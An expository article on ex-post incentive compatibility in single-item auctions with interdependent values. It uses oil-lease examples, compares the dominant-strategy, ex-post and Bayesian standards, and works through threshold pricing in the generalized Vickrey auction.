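# Ex-post incentive compatibility in single-item auctions with private signals

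## Selling one item when each bidder knows part of its value

A seller with a single item usually wants it to go to the buyer with the most use for it, at a reasonable price, but the buyers have information that the seller lacks and may gain by misreporting it. One standard for addressing this problem is ex-post incentive compatibility, which requires that, whatever information the bidders have, none of them would gain by misreporting it when the others report truthfully. The standard matters most when one bidder's information affects what the item is worth to the others.

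### Signals, values and payoffs

Drilling rights are the usual example of an item whose value each bidder knows only in part. Milgrom and Weber (1982) report in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* that oil companies paid $2.8 billion for rights to 147 tracts in the Gulf of Mexico on a single day in September 1980. Nobody knows before the sale how much oil lies under a tract. Each firm runs seismic and other geological tests, keeps the results to itself and forms an estimate, which it would probably revise if it saw a competitor's results.

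Economists model this with n bidders. Bidder i privately observes a signal s_i, usually a single number, and s is the list of all the signals. A value function v_i(s) gives the item's value to bidder i, which always rises with her own signal. In the oil case, v_i(s) is an expectation. Even if the firms pooled all their tests, some doubt would remain until somebody drilled, so v_i(s) is the best estimate that the pooled tests allow. The usual assumption is that everyone knows the value functions and only the signals are private. Dasgupta and Maskin (2000), in *Efficient Auctions*, call it a strong assumption that even the bidders know these functions, let alone the seller. Using a single number is also restrictive, because it has to summarize everything a bidder knows about the item and about the others' signals.

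Values come in three kinds. With private values, a bidder's value depends only on her own signal, and in the simplest case v_i(s) = s_i. Milgrom and Weber think this fits nondurable consumer goods, since enjoyment of a bottle of wine, for example, is personal. With common values, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Suppose three oil firms have identical costs and the best estimate of a tract's worth is the average of their test results. If the results are $50 million, $100 million and $120 million, the tract is worth an estimated $90 million to each firm.

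Interdependent values take in every case where a bidder's value depends in some way on the others' signals. Common values are the extreme case, and most real sales lie somewhere short of it. The buyer of a painting has her own taste, but she also cares whether it is authentic and what it would fetch on resale, and other bidders may know something about both. For a small example with numbers, take two firms with v_1(s) = s_1 + ½s_2 and v_2(s) = s_2 + ½s_1, so that each gives full weight to its own test and half weight to its rival's. With signals of 60 and 40 the tract is worth 80 to firm 1 and 70 to firm 2. (Readers who go to the literature should know that some authors, Dasgupta and Maskin among them, say "common values" for any interdependence and "pure common values" for the case where everyone's value is the same.)

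A bidder i who wins and pays p gets a payoff of v_i(s) − p, and a bidder who loses and pays nothing gets zero. Most of the theory assumes bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. A mechanism is a rule that determines who wins and how much each bidder pays, based on what the bidders do, such as writing down numbers or deciding whether to stay in or drop out. An auction is efficient if the item goes to the bidder with the highest value given all the signals, including those she has not seen.

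Resale does not always correct an inefficient auction, because a few traders who hide their values can fail to trade efficiently afterward, just as they can in the original sale. Eric Maskin's *Auctions and Efficiency* gives an example. Buyer 1 has won an item she values at 1 and believes buyer 2's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. If she offers to resell at price p, buyer 2 accepts with probability ½(2 − p), so her expected gain is ½(2 − p)(p − 1), which is largest at p = 3/2. At that price, she keeps the item whenever buyer 2's value is between 1 and 3/2, even though buyer 2 values it more.

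### Why bidding one's value works when one knows it

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others'. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* proposed this rule and argued that each bidder should bid her full value for the item.

Suppose the item is worth 100 to a bidder. Her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, which is the highest rival bid. If the highest rival bid is 80, she wins and pays 80 with any bid above 80, so lowering her bid from 100 to 90 gains her nothing, and lowering it below 80 loses her a profit of 20. If the highest rival bid is 120, she can win only by bidding more than 120, and then she pays 120 for something worth 100 to her. A bid of 100 therefore wins whenever winning is profitable and loses whenever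 it is not.

Her best bid is still 100 however her rivals choose their bids, so bidding her value is a dominant strategy. When every bidder follows it, the item goes to the one who values it most, and the auction is efficient. Vickrey also saw a practical benefit, since a bidder can simply appraise the item for herself without guessing what others will bid, as she must if the winner pays her own bid. He assumed that the bidders do not collude.

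### Why the argument breaks

When values are interdependent, as they can be for oil firms bidding on a tract, a bidder does not know her own value because it depends partly on other bidders' information. Perry and Reny (1999) observe in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction* that bidding one's value, the dominant strategy in Vickrey's auction when bidders know their values, is then not feasible.

Letting each firm bid its best guess of the tract's value does not restore a dominant strategy, because no bid is best against everything a rival might do. In the two-firm example, suppose firm 1 has a signal of 60, so its value is 60 plus half of firm 2's signal, and firm 2 bids 100. If firm 2 is an aggressive bidder with a signal of only 40, the tract is worth 80 to firm 1, which would lose 20 by winning at that price. If firm 2 is a cautious bidder with a signal of 100, the tract is worth 110, and firm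 1 should want to win. Whether firm 1 should want to win against a bid of 100 therefore depends on how firm 2 turns its signal into a bid.

Milgrom and Weber show that a symmetric second-price auction still has an equilibrium in which each bidder bids what the item would be worth, on average, if the strongest rival signal were equal to her own. In the example, this means bidding one and a half times one's signal, so firm 1 bids 90. If firm 2 follows the same rule, its bid of 100 implies a signal of about 67, which makes the item worth about 93 to firm 1. Firm 1 is therefore better off losing than winning at a price of 100. This conclusion depends on firm 2 following the rule, whereas Vickrey's guarantee holds however the others bid. How much weaker the guarantee is here depends on which standard of incentive compatibility one uses.

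### The winner's curse

A bidder who ignores all this and bids her own estimate can lose money on average when she wins, which is called the winner's curse. Suppose a tract is worth 100 to whichever of four firms gets it. Each firm independently estimates the tract's value at 80 or 120 with equal chance, so the estimates are right on average. All four bid their estimates in a second-price auction. The price is 120 if at least two firms drew the high estimate, which happens in 11 cases out of 16, and 80 otherwise. The average price is therefore 107.5, and the winner loses 7.5 on average. The loss grows with more bidders, and with ten firms the average price is above 119.

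The winner learns that the other estimates were no higher than hers, so the tract's expected value is lower than her own test suggested. A careful bidder allows for this by asking, before she bids, what the tract would be worth if her estimate were the highest.

In 1971, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell argued that this pattern explained the oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) describes later work on lease sales that supports the underlying theory. Kenneth Hendricks and Robert Porter compared firms that already owned a neighbouring tract, and so knew more, with firms that did not. The theory implies that the neighbours should make money on average, while the others should only break even, with losses on the tracts for which no neighbour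 bid. The lease data matched these predictions, which is evidence that firms in this market hold private information about a shared value and that the uninformed ones need to bid cautiously.

### From Vickrey to Maskin

Vickrey's analysis dealt with private values. Robert Wilson started from a case study of offshore oil leases, where the bidders had only rough estimates of something that mattered to all of them. He published a model of such a sale, known as the mineral-rights model, in 1969 and extended it in 1977. In his Nobel lecture, *Strategic Analysis of Auctions* (2021), Wilson recalls that the executives he advised often cared more about "bidding to win" than about improving their valuations. His model gives every bidder the same value, so the sale is efficient whoever wins, and only the price remains to be settled.

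Milgrom and Weber (1982) brought private and common values into one framework, assuming symmetric bidders. Symmetry here means that each bidder's value depends in the same way on her own signal and on the others' signals. Maskin (1992) dropped this assumption and showed that with two bidders the second-price auction is still efficient under single crossing, the condition that raising a bidder's signal raises her own value at least as much as any rival's.

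A third bidder is enough to spoil the result, and an example from Maskin's later lecture makes it plain why. The value functions are

v_1 = s_1 + ⅔s_2 + ⅓s_3

v_2 = s_2 + ⅓s_1 + ⅔s_3

v_3 = s_3

Let s_1 = s_2 = 1. If s_3 is 0.7, the values are 1.9, 1.8 and 0.7, and bidder 1 should win. If s_3 is 1.3, they are 2.1, 2.2 and 1.3, and bidder 2 should win. In a sealed second-price auction, however, bidders 1 and 2 each bid based only on their own signals, which are the same in both cases. Which of them bids more cannot depend on bidder 3's signal, so the auction gets at least one of the two cases wrong. An efficient auction has to use bidder 3's signal to choose between the other two.

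### Four formats, and what truth means in each

The sealed-bid second-price auction cannot do that. Its truthful response is to bid one's value, which a bidder can do only if she knows her value.

The most direct remedy is to have each bidder report a signal. The auctioneer puts the reports into the value functions and gives the item to the bidder with the highest computed value. The price is also computed from the reports, using a formula that has to be chosen carefully. In Maskin's example, bidder 1 gets the item if bidder 3 reports 0.7, and bidder 2 gets it if bidder 3 reports 1.3. Birulin and Izmalkov (2009) point out in *On Efficiency of the English Auction* that the auctioneer must know everything the bidders commonly know, and that the bidders must trust the auctioneer to do the calculations honestly.

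A price clock is a simplified English auction. The price rises from zero, bidders leave publicly and for good, and the last one pays the price at which the second-to-last left. Milgrom and Weber had in mind a Japanese variant in which each bidder holds down a button for as long as she wants to stay in. The truthful response, in Birulin and Izmalkov's words, is to "drop out when the price reaches what you believe your value is". That belief never changes with private values, but with interdependent values it changes each time a rival leaves, because the price at which she left gives information about her signal. In Maskin's example, bidder 3 leaves at 0.7 or at 1.3, and bidders 1 and 2 can then work out which of the two cases they are in. If there are only two bidders, the first departure ends the auction before anyone can use that information, so the clock amounts to a sealed second-price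 auction.

A signal clock raises signal levels instead of prices. In the version in *Prior-Free Clock Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values* (Gkatzelis, Patel and colleagues, 2021), each bidder faces a personal level that never falls, and she may leave at any point, giving up the item for good. The winner pays at least her value computed from the final levels on everyone's clocks. A truthful bidder accepts a level only if her signal is at least that high. If the levels go up in steps of 0.1, a bidder with a signal of 0.7 accepts 0.7 and leaves at 0.8. The auctioneer then knows her signal exactly, but knows only that the signal of a bidder who is still in is no lower than the level she last accepted.

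## Choosing the standard: dominant-strategy, ex-post or Bayesian truthfulness

Under dominant-strategy truthfulness, telling the truth is a bidder's best response whatever the other bidders do. Under ex-post truthfulness, it is best for every set of signals, provided the others are truthful, and under Bayesian truthfulness it is best only on average. Stronger standards rule out more auctions, while weaker ones require the designer and the bidders to know more about each other.

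### The three conditions

Suppose each bidder reports a signal. Write r for the list of reports, x_i(r) for the probability that bidder i gets the item and p_i(r) for what she pays. In the notation that Loiseau, Mauras and Xu (2026) use in *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence*, up to a change of letters, her payoff when the true signals are s is

u_i(r; s) = x_i(r)·v_i(s) − p_i(r).

The reports determine who wins and what each bidder pays, and the true signals determine what the item is worth. Let s_−i and r_−i be the signals and reports of the bidders other than i.

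An auction is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if, for every bidder i, all signals s, every report r_i she might make and all reports r_−i by the others,

u_i(s_i, r_−i; s) ≥ u_i(r_i, r_−i; s).

It is ex-post incentive compatible if, for every i, s and r_i,

u_i(s_i, s_−i; s) ≥ u_i(r_i, s_−i; s).

It is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every i, s_i and r_i,

E[u_i(s_i, s_−i; s) | s_i] ≥ E[u_i(r_i, s_−i; s) | s_i],

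where E is an average over the others' signals, weighted by how likely bidder i thinks they are, given her own.

Under the dominant-strategy condition, a bidder need not assume anything about the others, because truthful reporting is best for her even if they lie or bid at random. Under the ex-post condition, she has to assume that the others report truthfully, but she needs no beliefs about their signals. Under the Bayesian condition, she has to assume that the others report truthfully and that the probabilities she assigns to their signals are right, because with other probabilities a different report might do better.

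Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility implies ex-post incentive compatibility, which implies Bayesian incentive compatibility. Setting the others' reports r_−i equal to their signals s_−i in the dominant-strategy inequality gives the ex-post inequality. Since the ex-post inequality holds for every s_−i, it also holds for any weighted average over s_−i, so an ex-post incentive compatible auction is Bayesian incentive compatible whatever the bidders believe. Conversely, an auction that is Bayesian incentive compatible for every possible belief is ex-post incentive compatible, because a bidder might be certain that the others' signals are one particular list, and her Bayesian inequality is then the ex-post inequality at that list.

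The incentive conditions do not ensure that bidders are willing to take part. An auction is ex-post individually rational if a truthful bidder never ends with a loss when the others are truthful, and interim individually rational if, knowing only her own signal, she does not expect a loss. A fee of 1 that every bidder pays, win or lose, lowers the payoff from every report equally, so it leaves all three incentive conditions intact, but every loser ends up 1 worse off.

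The definitions also apply to auctions in which people submit bids instead of signals. If bidders in equilibrium turn their signals into bids by some rule, the seller could ask for the signals and apply the rule for them, so that reporting truthfully would amount to following the rule. By this argument, which economists call the revelation principle, a sealed-bid auction meets the ex-post standard when its bidding rules form an ex-post equilibrium, meaning that no bidder would regret her bid after learning every signal if the others follow their rules.

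### With private values, two of the conditions coincide

If bidder i's value depends only on her own signal, v_i(s) is just v_i(s_i), and the ex-post inequality becomes

x_i(s_i, s_−i)·v_i(s_i) − p_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ x_i(r_i, s_−i)·v_i(s_i) − p_i(r_i, s_−i).

The others' signals now affect the bidder only through their reports. The inequality holds for every list of signals the others could have, and any list of reports they could make, true or false, is such a list. It therefore holds for every r_−i, which is the dominant-strategy condition. Goyal and Narayanan (2021) note this equivalence in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* and treat the dominant-strategy theory of private-value auctions as a special case of the ex-post theory.

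With interdependent values, the proof of dominant-strategy truthfulness fails because bidder i's value v_i(s) also depends on the rivals' signals s_−i. A rival's false report can change the outcome of the auction without changing what the item is worth to bidder i.

### An auction that is ex-post but not dominant-strategy

Two bidders have values v_i(s) = 2s_i + s_j, where j is the other bidder, with signals between 0 and 1. They take part in a sealed second-price auction, and each bids 3s_i, following Milgrom and Weber's rule of bidding as if the rival's signal equalled one's own. If bidder i wins, she pays 3s_j and gains

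2s_i + s_j − 3s_j = 2(s_i − s_j).

This is positive when her signal is higher, which is also when her bid wins. If her signal is lower, outbidding her rival would cost her money. So neither bidder ever regrets her bid. The calculation uses no probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether the signals are correlated or whether the bidders agree about how likely each signal is.

Now suppose the rival has a signal of 0.2 but bids as if it were 0.5, so he bids 1.5 instead of 0.6. A truthful bidder with a signal of 0.6 bids 1.8, wins, and pays 1.5 for an item worth 1.4 to her. She would have done better to bid less than 1.5.

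Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*, say that dominant strategies are too much to hope for when values are interdependent, because one bidder's misreport can cause another to be overcharged. In the present example, no useful auction has them. To see this for auctions without lotteries, fix the rival's report and suppose that bidder i wins with signals above some level t, strictly between 0 and 1, and loses with signals below it. Winning costs her p more than losing. If truth is dominant, winning must be worthwhile for a signal just above t even if the rival's true signal is 0, so 2t ≥ p. Losing must be at least as good for a signal just below t even if the rival's true signal is 1, so 2t + 1 ≤ p. These cannot both hold. A bidder's own signal therefore cannot affect whether she wins, and if the seller always sells, the item must go to the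 same bidder whatever anyone reports.

### An auction that is Bayesian but not ex-post

Three bidders compete in a sealed second-price auction, again for a single item, which is worth s_1 + s_2 + s_3 to each of them. The signals are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Consider a bidder with signal s, and let y be the higher of her two rivals' signals. The remaining signal lies between 0 and y and averages y/2, so the item is worth s + 1.5y on average. If her rivals bid 2.5 times their signals, she pays 2.5y when she wins, and her average gain is s − y. She therefore wants to win only when y is below s, and bidding 2.5s achieves that. It is an equilibrium for every bidder to bid 2.5 times her signal, so the Bayesian condition holds.

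At signals of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the bids are 1.5, 1.25 and 0.25, so the winner pays 1.25 for an item worth 1.2. Her bid allowed for a third signal of 0.25, the average when y is 0.5, but the actual one was 0.1. Had she known this, she would have bid below 1.25 and lost. Losers can also regret their bids. At signals of 0.6, 0.58 and 0.58, the item is worth 1.76, and either losing bidder could have won it for 1.5.

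If z is the lowest signal, the winner's gain is s + z − 1.5y. It averages 0.25, but it is negative in one auction out of six, and at worst she pays 2.5 for an item worth 2, when the top two signals are 1 and the lowest is 0. The auction is interim individually rational and fails both ex-post conditions. (In an English auction with the same three bidders, the first to leave would reveal z before the other two had to decide.)

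The factor of 2.5 also depends on the uniform distribution. If high signals are more common, so that the probability of a signal below s is s², the lowest signal averages two-thirds of y and the equilibrium bid is 2⅔ times the signal. Bidders with different beliefs about the distribution will therefore calculate different bids, and each also has to guess what the others believe.

### The case for the ex-post standard

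Robert Wilson argued in 1987 that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. His example was one agent's probability assessment of another's preferences or information. He wrote that "[o]nly by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," a passage Bergemann and Morris (2012) quote at the start of *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. Economists now call this view the Wilson doctrine. Chung and Ely (2004), in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, describe the practical problem it addresses. An auctioneer may know the distribution of values fairly well from past sales, but she has no comparable data on what the bidders believe about one another or about one another's beliefs, because nobody observes these beliefs.

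An ex-post incentive compatible auction does not require such data, as the bids of 3s_i illustrate. But a bidder who bids 3s_i still has to know the value functions and be fairly sure that her rival is following the same rule.

*Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) lists the absence of regret among the advantages that ex-post equilibrium shares with dominant strategies. No bidder wants to change her strategy on her own, even after all the values are known. She therefore gains nothing by finding out her rivals' signals before the sale and has no reason to spend money on it. She also need not be risk-neutral. If the auction involves no lottery and v_i(s) is the item's certain worth to her, reporting truthfully gives her the best result for each list of signals, however cautious she is. In the three-bidder auction, by contrast, a bidder who especially dislikes losses might want to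 bid less than 2.5 times her signal.

It is less clear that a designer who knows little about beliefs should respond with a simple auction. Chung and Ely point out that the opposite seems more logical, because a designer who doubts an assumption can ask the bidders about it. The fewer assumptions she makes, the more she should ask. In the limit, she would ask each bidder for her signal, her beliefs about the others' signals, her beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. An auction that asks only for signals might miss useful information.

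*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) compares ex-post implementation with Bayesian implementation on every type space. A type space describes the signals and beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, that the participants might have. In the Bayesian case, the outcome may depend on reported beliefs as well as signals. The two kinds of implementation are equivalent in what the paper calls separable environments. These include any problem in which the designer has one intended outcome for each list of signals, and any in which payoffs are value minus money and payments are unrestricted. An ordinary efficient auction is of the second kind, since the seller can keep whatever the bidders pay. So if some mechanism gets the item to the bidder with the highest value under all possible beliefs, an ex-post incentive compatible mechanism does too, without asking about beliefs.

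The equivalence can fail when the designer would accept any of several outcomes for the same signals. She can then let the choice among them depend on the participants' beliefs, and a choice that keeps people truthful under one set of beliefs may not do so under another. Bergemann and Morris find that the equivalence also fails in some problems where payoffs are value minus payment but the budget has to balance, so that whatever one participant pays, another receives.

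This result does not cover a seller who cares about revenue. Chung and Ely explain that the mechanism that earns the most almost always depends on the bidders' beliefs as well as their values. For private values, they offer a worst-case argument for dominant-strategy auctions. A dominant-strategy auction has the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe, while a Bayesian auction that works well for some beliefs may do badly for others. They prove that, if the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, there is a set of beliefs under which no mechanism earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction. With two bidders who each have two possible values, this holds if each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. Without the regularity condition, the argument can fail. Chung and Ely give a distribution of values for which no seller maximizing expected revenue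 would choose a dominant-strategy auction, whatever she thought the bidders believed.

*On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2021) extends the worst-case argument to interdependent values. The argument still works when the other bidders' signals affect how much the item is worth to a bidder but never change the ranking of her own possible signals. This covers the usual case, where each signal is a single number and a higher number always means a higher value for the bidder who holds it. The ranking can reverse if she knows several things about the item. For instance, a firm that has tested a tract for both oil and gas might rank two sets of results differently depending on what a rival knows about the gas price. For such reversals, the published version (Yamashita and Zhu, 2022) has a stronger negative result: some mechanism that is not ex-post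 incentive compatible earns strictly more on average than any that is, under every belief structure the paper allows.

### What the standard costs

A designer who insists on the ex-post standard gives up some gains that were never very dependable. When signals are correlated, the Bayesian standard lets the seller use side bets, which Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean introduced in the 1980s. Suppose two bidders each have a high or a low signal, and the signals match with probability 0.8. In addition to the auction, each bidder receives an amount *a* if the two reports match and pays 4*a* if they do not. A truthful bidder breaks even on average, because 0.8*a* − 0.2 × 4*a* = 0. A bidder who lies matches with probability only 0.2 and loses 3*a* on average. If *a* is large enough, the bets deter any lie, and the seller can charge truthful bidders nearly all that the item is worth to them on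 average. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) cites these bets, which allow a designer to reach the ideal outcome in almost every case with correlated signals, before turning to ex-post mechanisms as the natural alternative.

The bets are not ex-post incentive compatible. A truthful bidder whose rival has the other signal pays 4a, and would have received a by lying. The bets also depend heavily on the probabilities. If a bidder thinks the chance of a match is 0.7 instead of 0.8, she expects to lose 0.5a by being truthful, and with a large a she will not take part. Bergemann and Morris (2012) credit Zvika Neeman with showing that full extraction fails once a bidder's beliefs no longer correspond one-to-one to her values.

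Trade between one seller and one buyer can suffer a more serious loss. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only the seller has a signal, s, uniform between 0 and 1. With round numbers in place of the paper's constants, the item is worth s + 0.1 to the seller and 10s to the buyer. These values average 0.6 and 5, and trade is desirable for nearly every s. Yet trade never occurs under any mechanism that is both ex-post incentive compatible and ex-post individually rational.

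When s is 0, the item is worth nothing to the buyer and 0.1 to the seller, so any price would leave one of them with a loss, and they cannot trade. A seller with a higher signal is more reluctant to sell. If reporting a high signal made a sale more likely, and a seller with that signal preferred those terms, a seller with a lower signal would prefer them too and would lie to get them. Ex-post incentive compatibility therefore implies that the probability of trade cannot rise with s. Since it is zero at s = 0, it is zero for every s.

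A posted price of 1.1 does far better. The seller always accepts because the item is never worth more than that to her, so her acceptance gives the buyer no information. The buyer expects to gain 5 − 1.1 = 3.9 and also accepts. The final owner values the item at 5 on average, compared with 0.6 if there is no trade, and this ratio grows without limit as the constants become more extreme.

Dobzinski and colleagues prove this for the two ex-post conditions together, but the posted price violates only one of them. It is ex-post incentive compatible, since both sides always accept and no report changes the outcome. It fails ex-post individual rationality because the buyer overpays whenever s is below 0.11. The example is therefore a reason to be careful about promising that nobody will ever lose, but not a reason to give up ex-post truthfulness. A designer could keep the posted price if the buyer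 is willing to commit before learning s and can bear a loss about one time in nine.

The example also differs from an auction because the seller holds the information and the budget has to balance. A higher signal adds ten times as much to the buyer's value as to the seller's own, which is the opposite of single crossing.

Moving to the Bayesian standard does not always restore trade either. In another example from Dobzinski and colleagues, the item is worth s² to the seller and 2s² to the buyer. At a price p below 1, the seller sells only if s² is at most p, and the buyer's average value in those cases is 2p/3, less than the price. At a price of 1 or more, she always sells, but the buyer's average value is only 2/3. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that no Bayesian incentive compatible, interim individually rational mechanism ever trades in this example.

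In some settings, the ex-post standard doesn't reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose every bidder values an item at the highest of all the signals, and the seller must sell it. With two bidders and uniform signals, she could post a price of 0.5 and flip a coin to choose the winner. Even a bidder with a signal of 0 expects the item to be worth 0.5 and is just willing to take part. But if the signals are 0.1 and 0.2, the winner pays 0.5 for an item worth 0.2. The seller could instead flip the coin and charge the winner the other bidder's signal. A bidder's report then affects neither her chance of winning nor her price, and the price never exceeds the item's value. The average revenue is still 0.5. Goyal and Narayanan prove more generally that when the item must be sold, mechanisms of this kind earn as much as the best Bayesian one.

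With private values, a designer can also replace Bayesian truthfulness with dominant-strategy truthfulness without changing any participant's average payoff. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* recalls that, in the standard settings, this is possible for every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism. The dominant-strategy mechanism may need lotteries, however. Without them, the two mechanisms give the same average payoffs only if they produce the same outcome for every list of signals.

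### Which standard to accept

With private values, a designer should normally require truthful bidding to be a dominant strategy. This is equivalent to the ex-post condition, and it protects bidders against mistaken or aggressive rivals. But she has to make sure that the values really are private. If a bidder would revise her own valuation after seeing a rival's appraisal, they are not, and that protection is lost.

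If values are interdependent, ex-post incentive compatibility is the sensible default, especially for a one-off sale or a new kind of asset, where there are no past results from which everyone could form the same probabilities. It is a reasonable guarantee when bidders understand the rules and expect one another to follow them, although the same auction may still have other equilibria in which bidders are not truthful. When bidders may not see why truth is best, a stricter standard is obvious ex-post equilibrium, which is most relevant to signal clocks.

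The designer should decide on individual rationality separately from the truthfulness standard. A large oil company that bids for dozens of tracts a year can accept an auction in which one winner in six loses money, if it profits on average. A small firm bidding for the only license it will ever hold may default if it loses money, and the seller then has to hold the auction again. For such bidders, ex-post individual rationality may be worth some lost efficiency.

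The Bayesian standard is acceptable when the bidders share good grounds for their probabilities, such as a long public record of similar sales, or when the ex-post conditions would rule out most worthwhile outcomes. A designer who relies on it should test the auction against other beliefs before using it. For the three-bidder auction, that means recalculating the bids under different distributions and checking how often and by how much the winner would overpay. If small changes in the assumed probabilities turn a truthful bidder's expected gain into a loss, as they do with the side bets, the auction is too fragile to use.

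## Setting the winner and the price when bidders report their signals

A seller who adopts the ex-post standard can ask bidders for sealed reports of their signals and compute the winner and the price from them. The rule for choosing the winner comes first, because it almost fully determines the price.

### The procedure

1. Fix the allocation rule, which assigns a winner to every possible list of reports.
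2. For each bidder, hold the others' reports fixed and check that her chance of winning never falls as a higher signal of her own raises her value. Economists call such a rule monotone.
3. Collect the reports, pick the winner, and find her threshold signal, the lowest signal with which she would still have won against the same reports.
4. Charge her the threshold price, which is her own value at the threshold signal and the others' reports. Losers pay nothing.

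Suppose two bidders have values v_1 = 2s_1 + s_2 and v_2 = s_1 + 3s_2, and the item goes to whichever has the higher computed value. They report signals of 0.8 and 0.3, so the values are 1.9 and 1.7 and bidder 1 wins. If her signal were t, her value would be 2t + 0.3 and her rival's would be t + 0.9. These are equal at t = 0.6, where her value is 1.5, so she pays 1.5 and gains 0.4.

Neither bidder could have gained by changing her report. Bidder 1 would have won at the same price with any report above 0.6 and lost with any report below it. Bidder 2 could have won only by reporting more than 0.4, and she would then have paid 2.0, her value at that threshold, for an item worth 1.7 to her.

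Bidder 2 may still complain that the item sold for 1.5 when she would have paid 1.7. It is worth 1.7 to her only because bidder 1's signal is 0.8. If that signal were 0.6, the item would be worth 1.5 to both bidders. The difference of 0.2 comes from bidder 1's own information, and charging bidder 1 for it would give her a reason to report a lower signal.

The obvious way to extend Vickrey's auction is to charge the winner the second-highest computed value, but her price would then depend on her own report. Bidder 1 would pay 1.7 if she reported truthfully. By reporting 0.61 instead, she would lower the computed values to 1.52 and 1.51, still win, and pay 1.51 for an item that is still worth 1.9 to her. With private values, underreporting would not lower her price, because her report does not affect her rival's value. Dasgupta and Maskin instead keep the feature of Vickrey's rule that the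 winner pays the lowest bid with which she would still have won. The threshold price applies this rule to signals, using the lowest signal with which she would still have won.

### Why truth is then a best response

Suppose the allocation rule is monotone and uses no lotteries, and the bidders other than i report their true signals s_−i. Then bidder i has a threshold t that depends only on s_−i (unless she loses with every signal, in which case her report makes no difference). She pays v_i(t, s_−i) if she wins and nothing if she loses, so her report can affect whether she wins but not the price.

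If her true signal is above t, the item is worth at least the price v_i(t, s_−i) to her, so winning is at least as good as losing, and a truthful report wins. If her signal is below t, the item is worth no more than the price, and a truthful report loses. At exactly t she is indifferent. Reporting truthfully is therefore a best response for every list of signals, and a truthful bidder never pays more than the item is worth to her, so the auction is ex-post incentive compatible and ex-post individually rational.

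The proof assumes that the other bidders report truthfully. If bidder 2 in the example reports 0.39 instead of 0.3, bidder 1's price rises to 1.95, and she loses 0.05 by truthfully reporting 0.8. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, require truthful reporting to be optimal whatever the others report, and find that an allocation rule must then meet a second condition in addition to monotonicity.

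### Why the rule has to be monotone

Let h and l be two possible signals of bidder i, with the others' signals fixed, and write x, p and v for her chance of winning, her payment and her value at each. Truth has to be at least as good as reporting l when her signal is h, and at least as good as reporting h when her signal is l:

x(h)·v(h) − p(h) ≥ x(l)·v(h) − p(l)

x(l)·v(l) − p(l) ≥ x(h)·v(l) − p(h)

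Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

[x(h) − x(l)]·[v(h) − v(l)] ≥ 0.

If the item is worth more to her at h than at l, her chance of winning at h must be at least as high. Since the payments have dropped out, no pricing scheme can make an allocation rule that violates this condition incentive compatible. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, in *Optimal and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design with Interdependent Values* (2013), proved that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when values strictly rise with the bidder's own signal, including for lotteries.

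Monotonicity also fixes the price when signals vary continuously and losers pay nothing. If the winner paid less than her threshold price, a bidder with a signal just below the threshold would exaggerate to win. If she paid more, a bidder just above the threshold would rather lose. When signals come in steps, more than one price can work. With steps of 0.1, and with ties going to bidder 1, her highest losing signal in the example is 0.5 and her lowest winning signal is 0.6. Any price from 1.3 to 1.5 gives her no reason to misreport, and the threshold price of 1.5 is the most the seller can charge.

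A seller who uses lotteries charges for each increase in the chance of winning at the signal where it occurs. Suppose that, against a report of 0.3, bidder 1 gets the item with probability ½ for signals from 0.2 to 0.6 and for certain above 0.6. Her values at those two signals are 0.7 and 1.5. With a signal of 0.8 she pays ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.1. When her chance changes smoothly, the sum becomes an integral. If a bidder with the lowest signal gets a payoff of zero, the payment is

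p_i(s) = x_i(s)·v_i(s) − ∫ x_i(t, s_−i)·(∂v_i/∂t) dt,

where t runs from the lowest signal up to s_i. The integral is the gain that she keeps.

Loiseau and colleagues point out that when an auction uses a lottery, telling the truth may be best on average over the auctioneer's random draw, but a bidder who learned the draw in advance might prefer to lie. The seller can avoid this by choosing at random among auctions that are each truthful and use no lottery.

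### The generalized Vickrey auction

The generalized Vickrey auction, which Maskin used in his 1992 paper, gives the item to the bidder with the highest computed value and charges her the threshold price. Single crossing makes its allocation rule monotone, meaning that if the others' signals stay fixed, a bidder who wins with some signal also wins with every higher one. When the winner's signal rises, her value rises by at least as much as any rival's, so no rival can overtake her.

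This auction gives the item to the bidder who values it most in the three-bidder example where a sealed second-price auction could not always do so. The values in that example are v_1 = s_1 + ⅔s_2 + ⅓s_3, v_2 = s_2 + ⅓s_1 + ⅔s_3 and v_3 = s_3. When s_1 and s_2 are both 1 and s_3 is 0.7, bidder 1 wins with a threshold signal of 0.85 and pays 1.75. When s_3 is 1.3 instead, bidder 2 wins with a threshold signal of 0.7 and pays 1.9.

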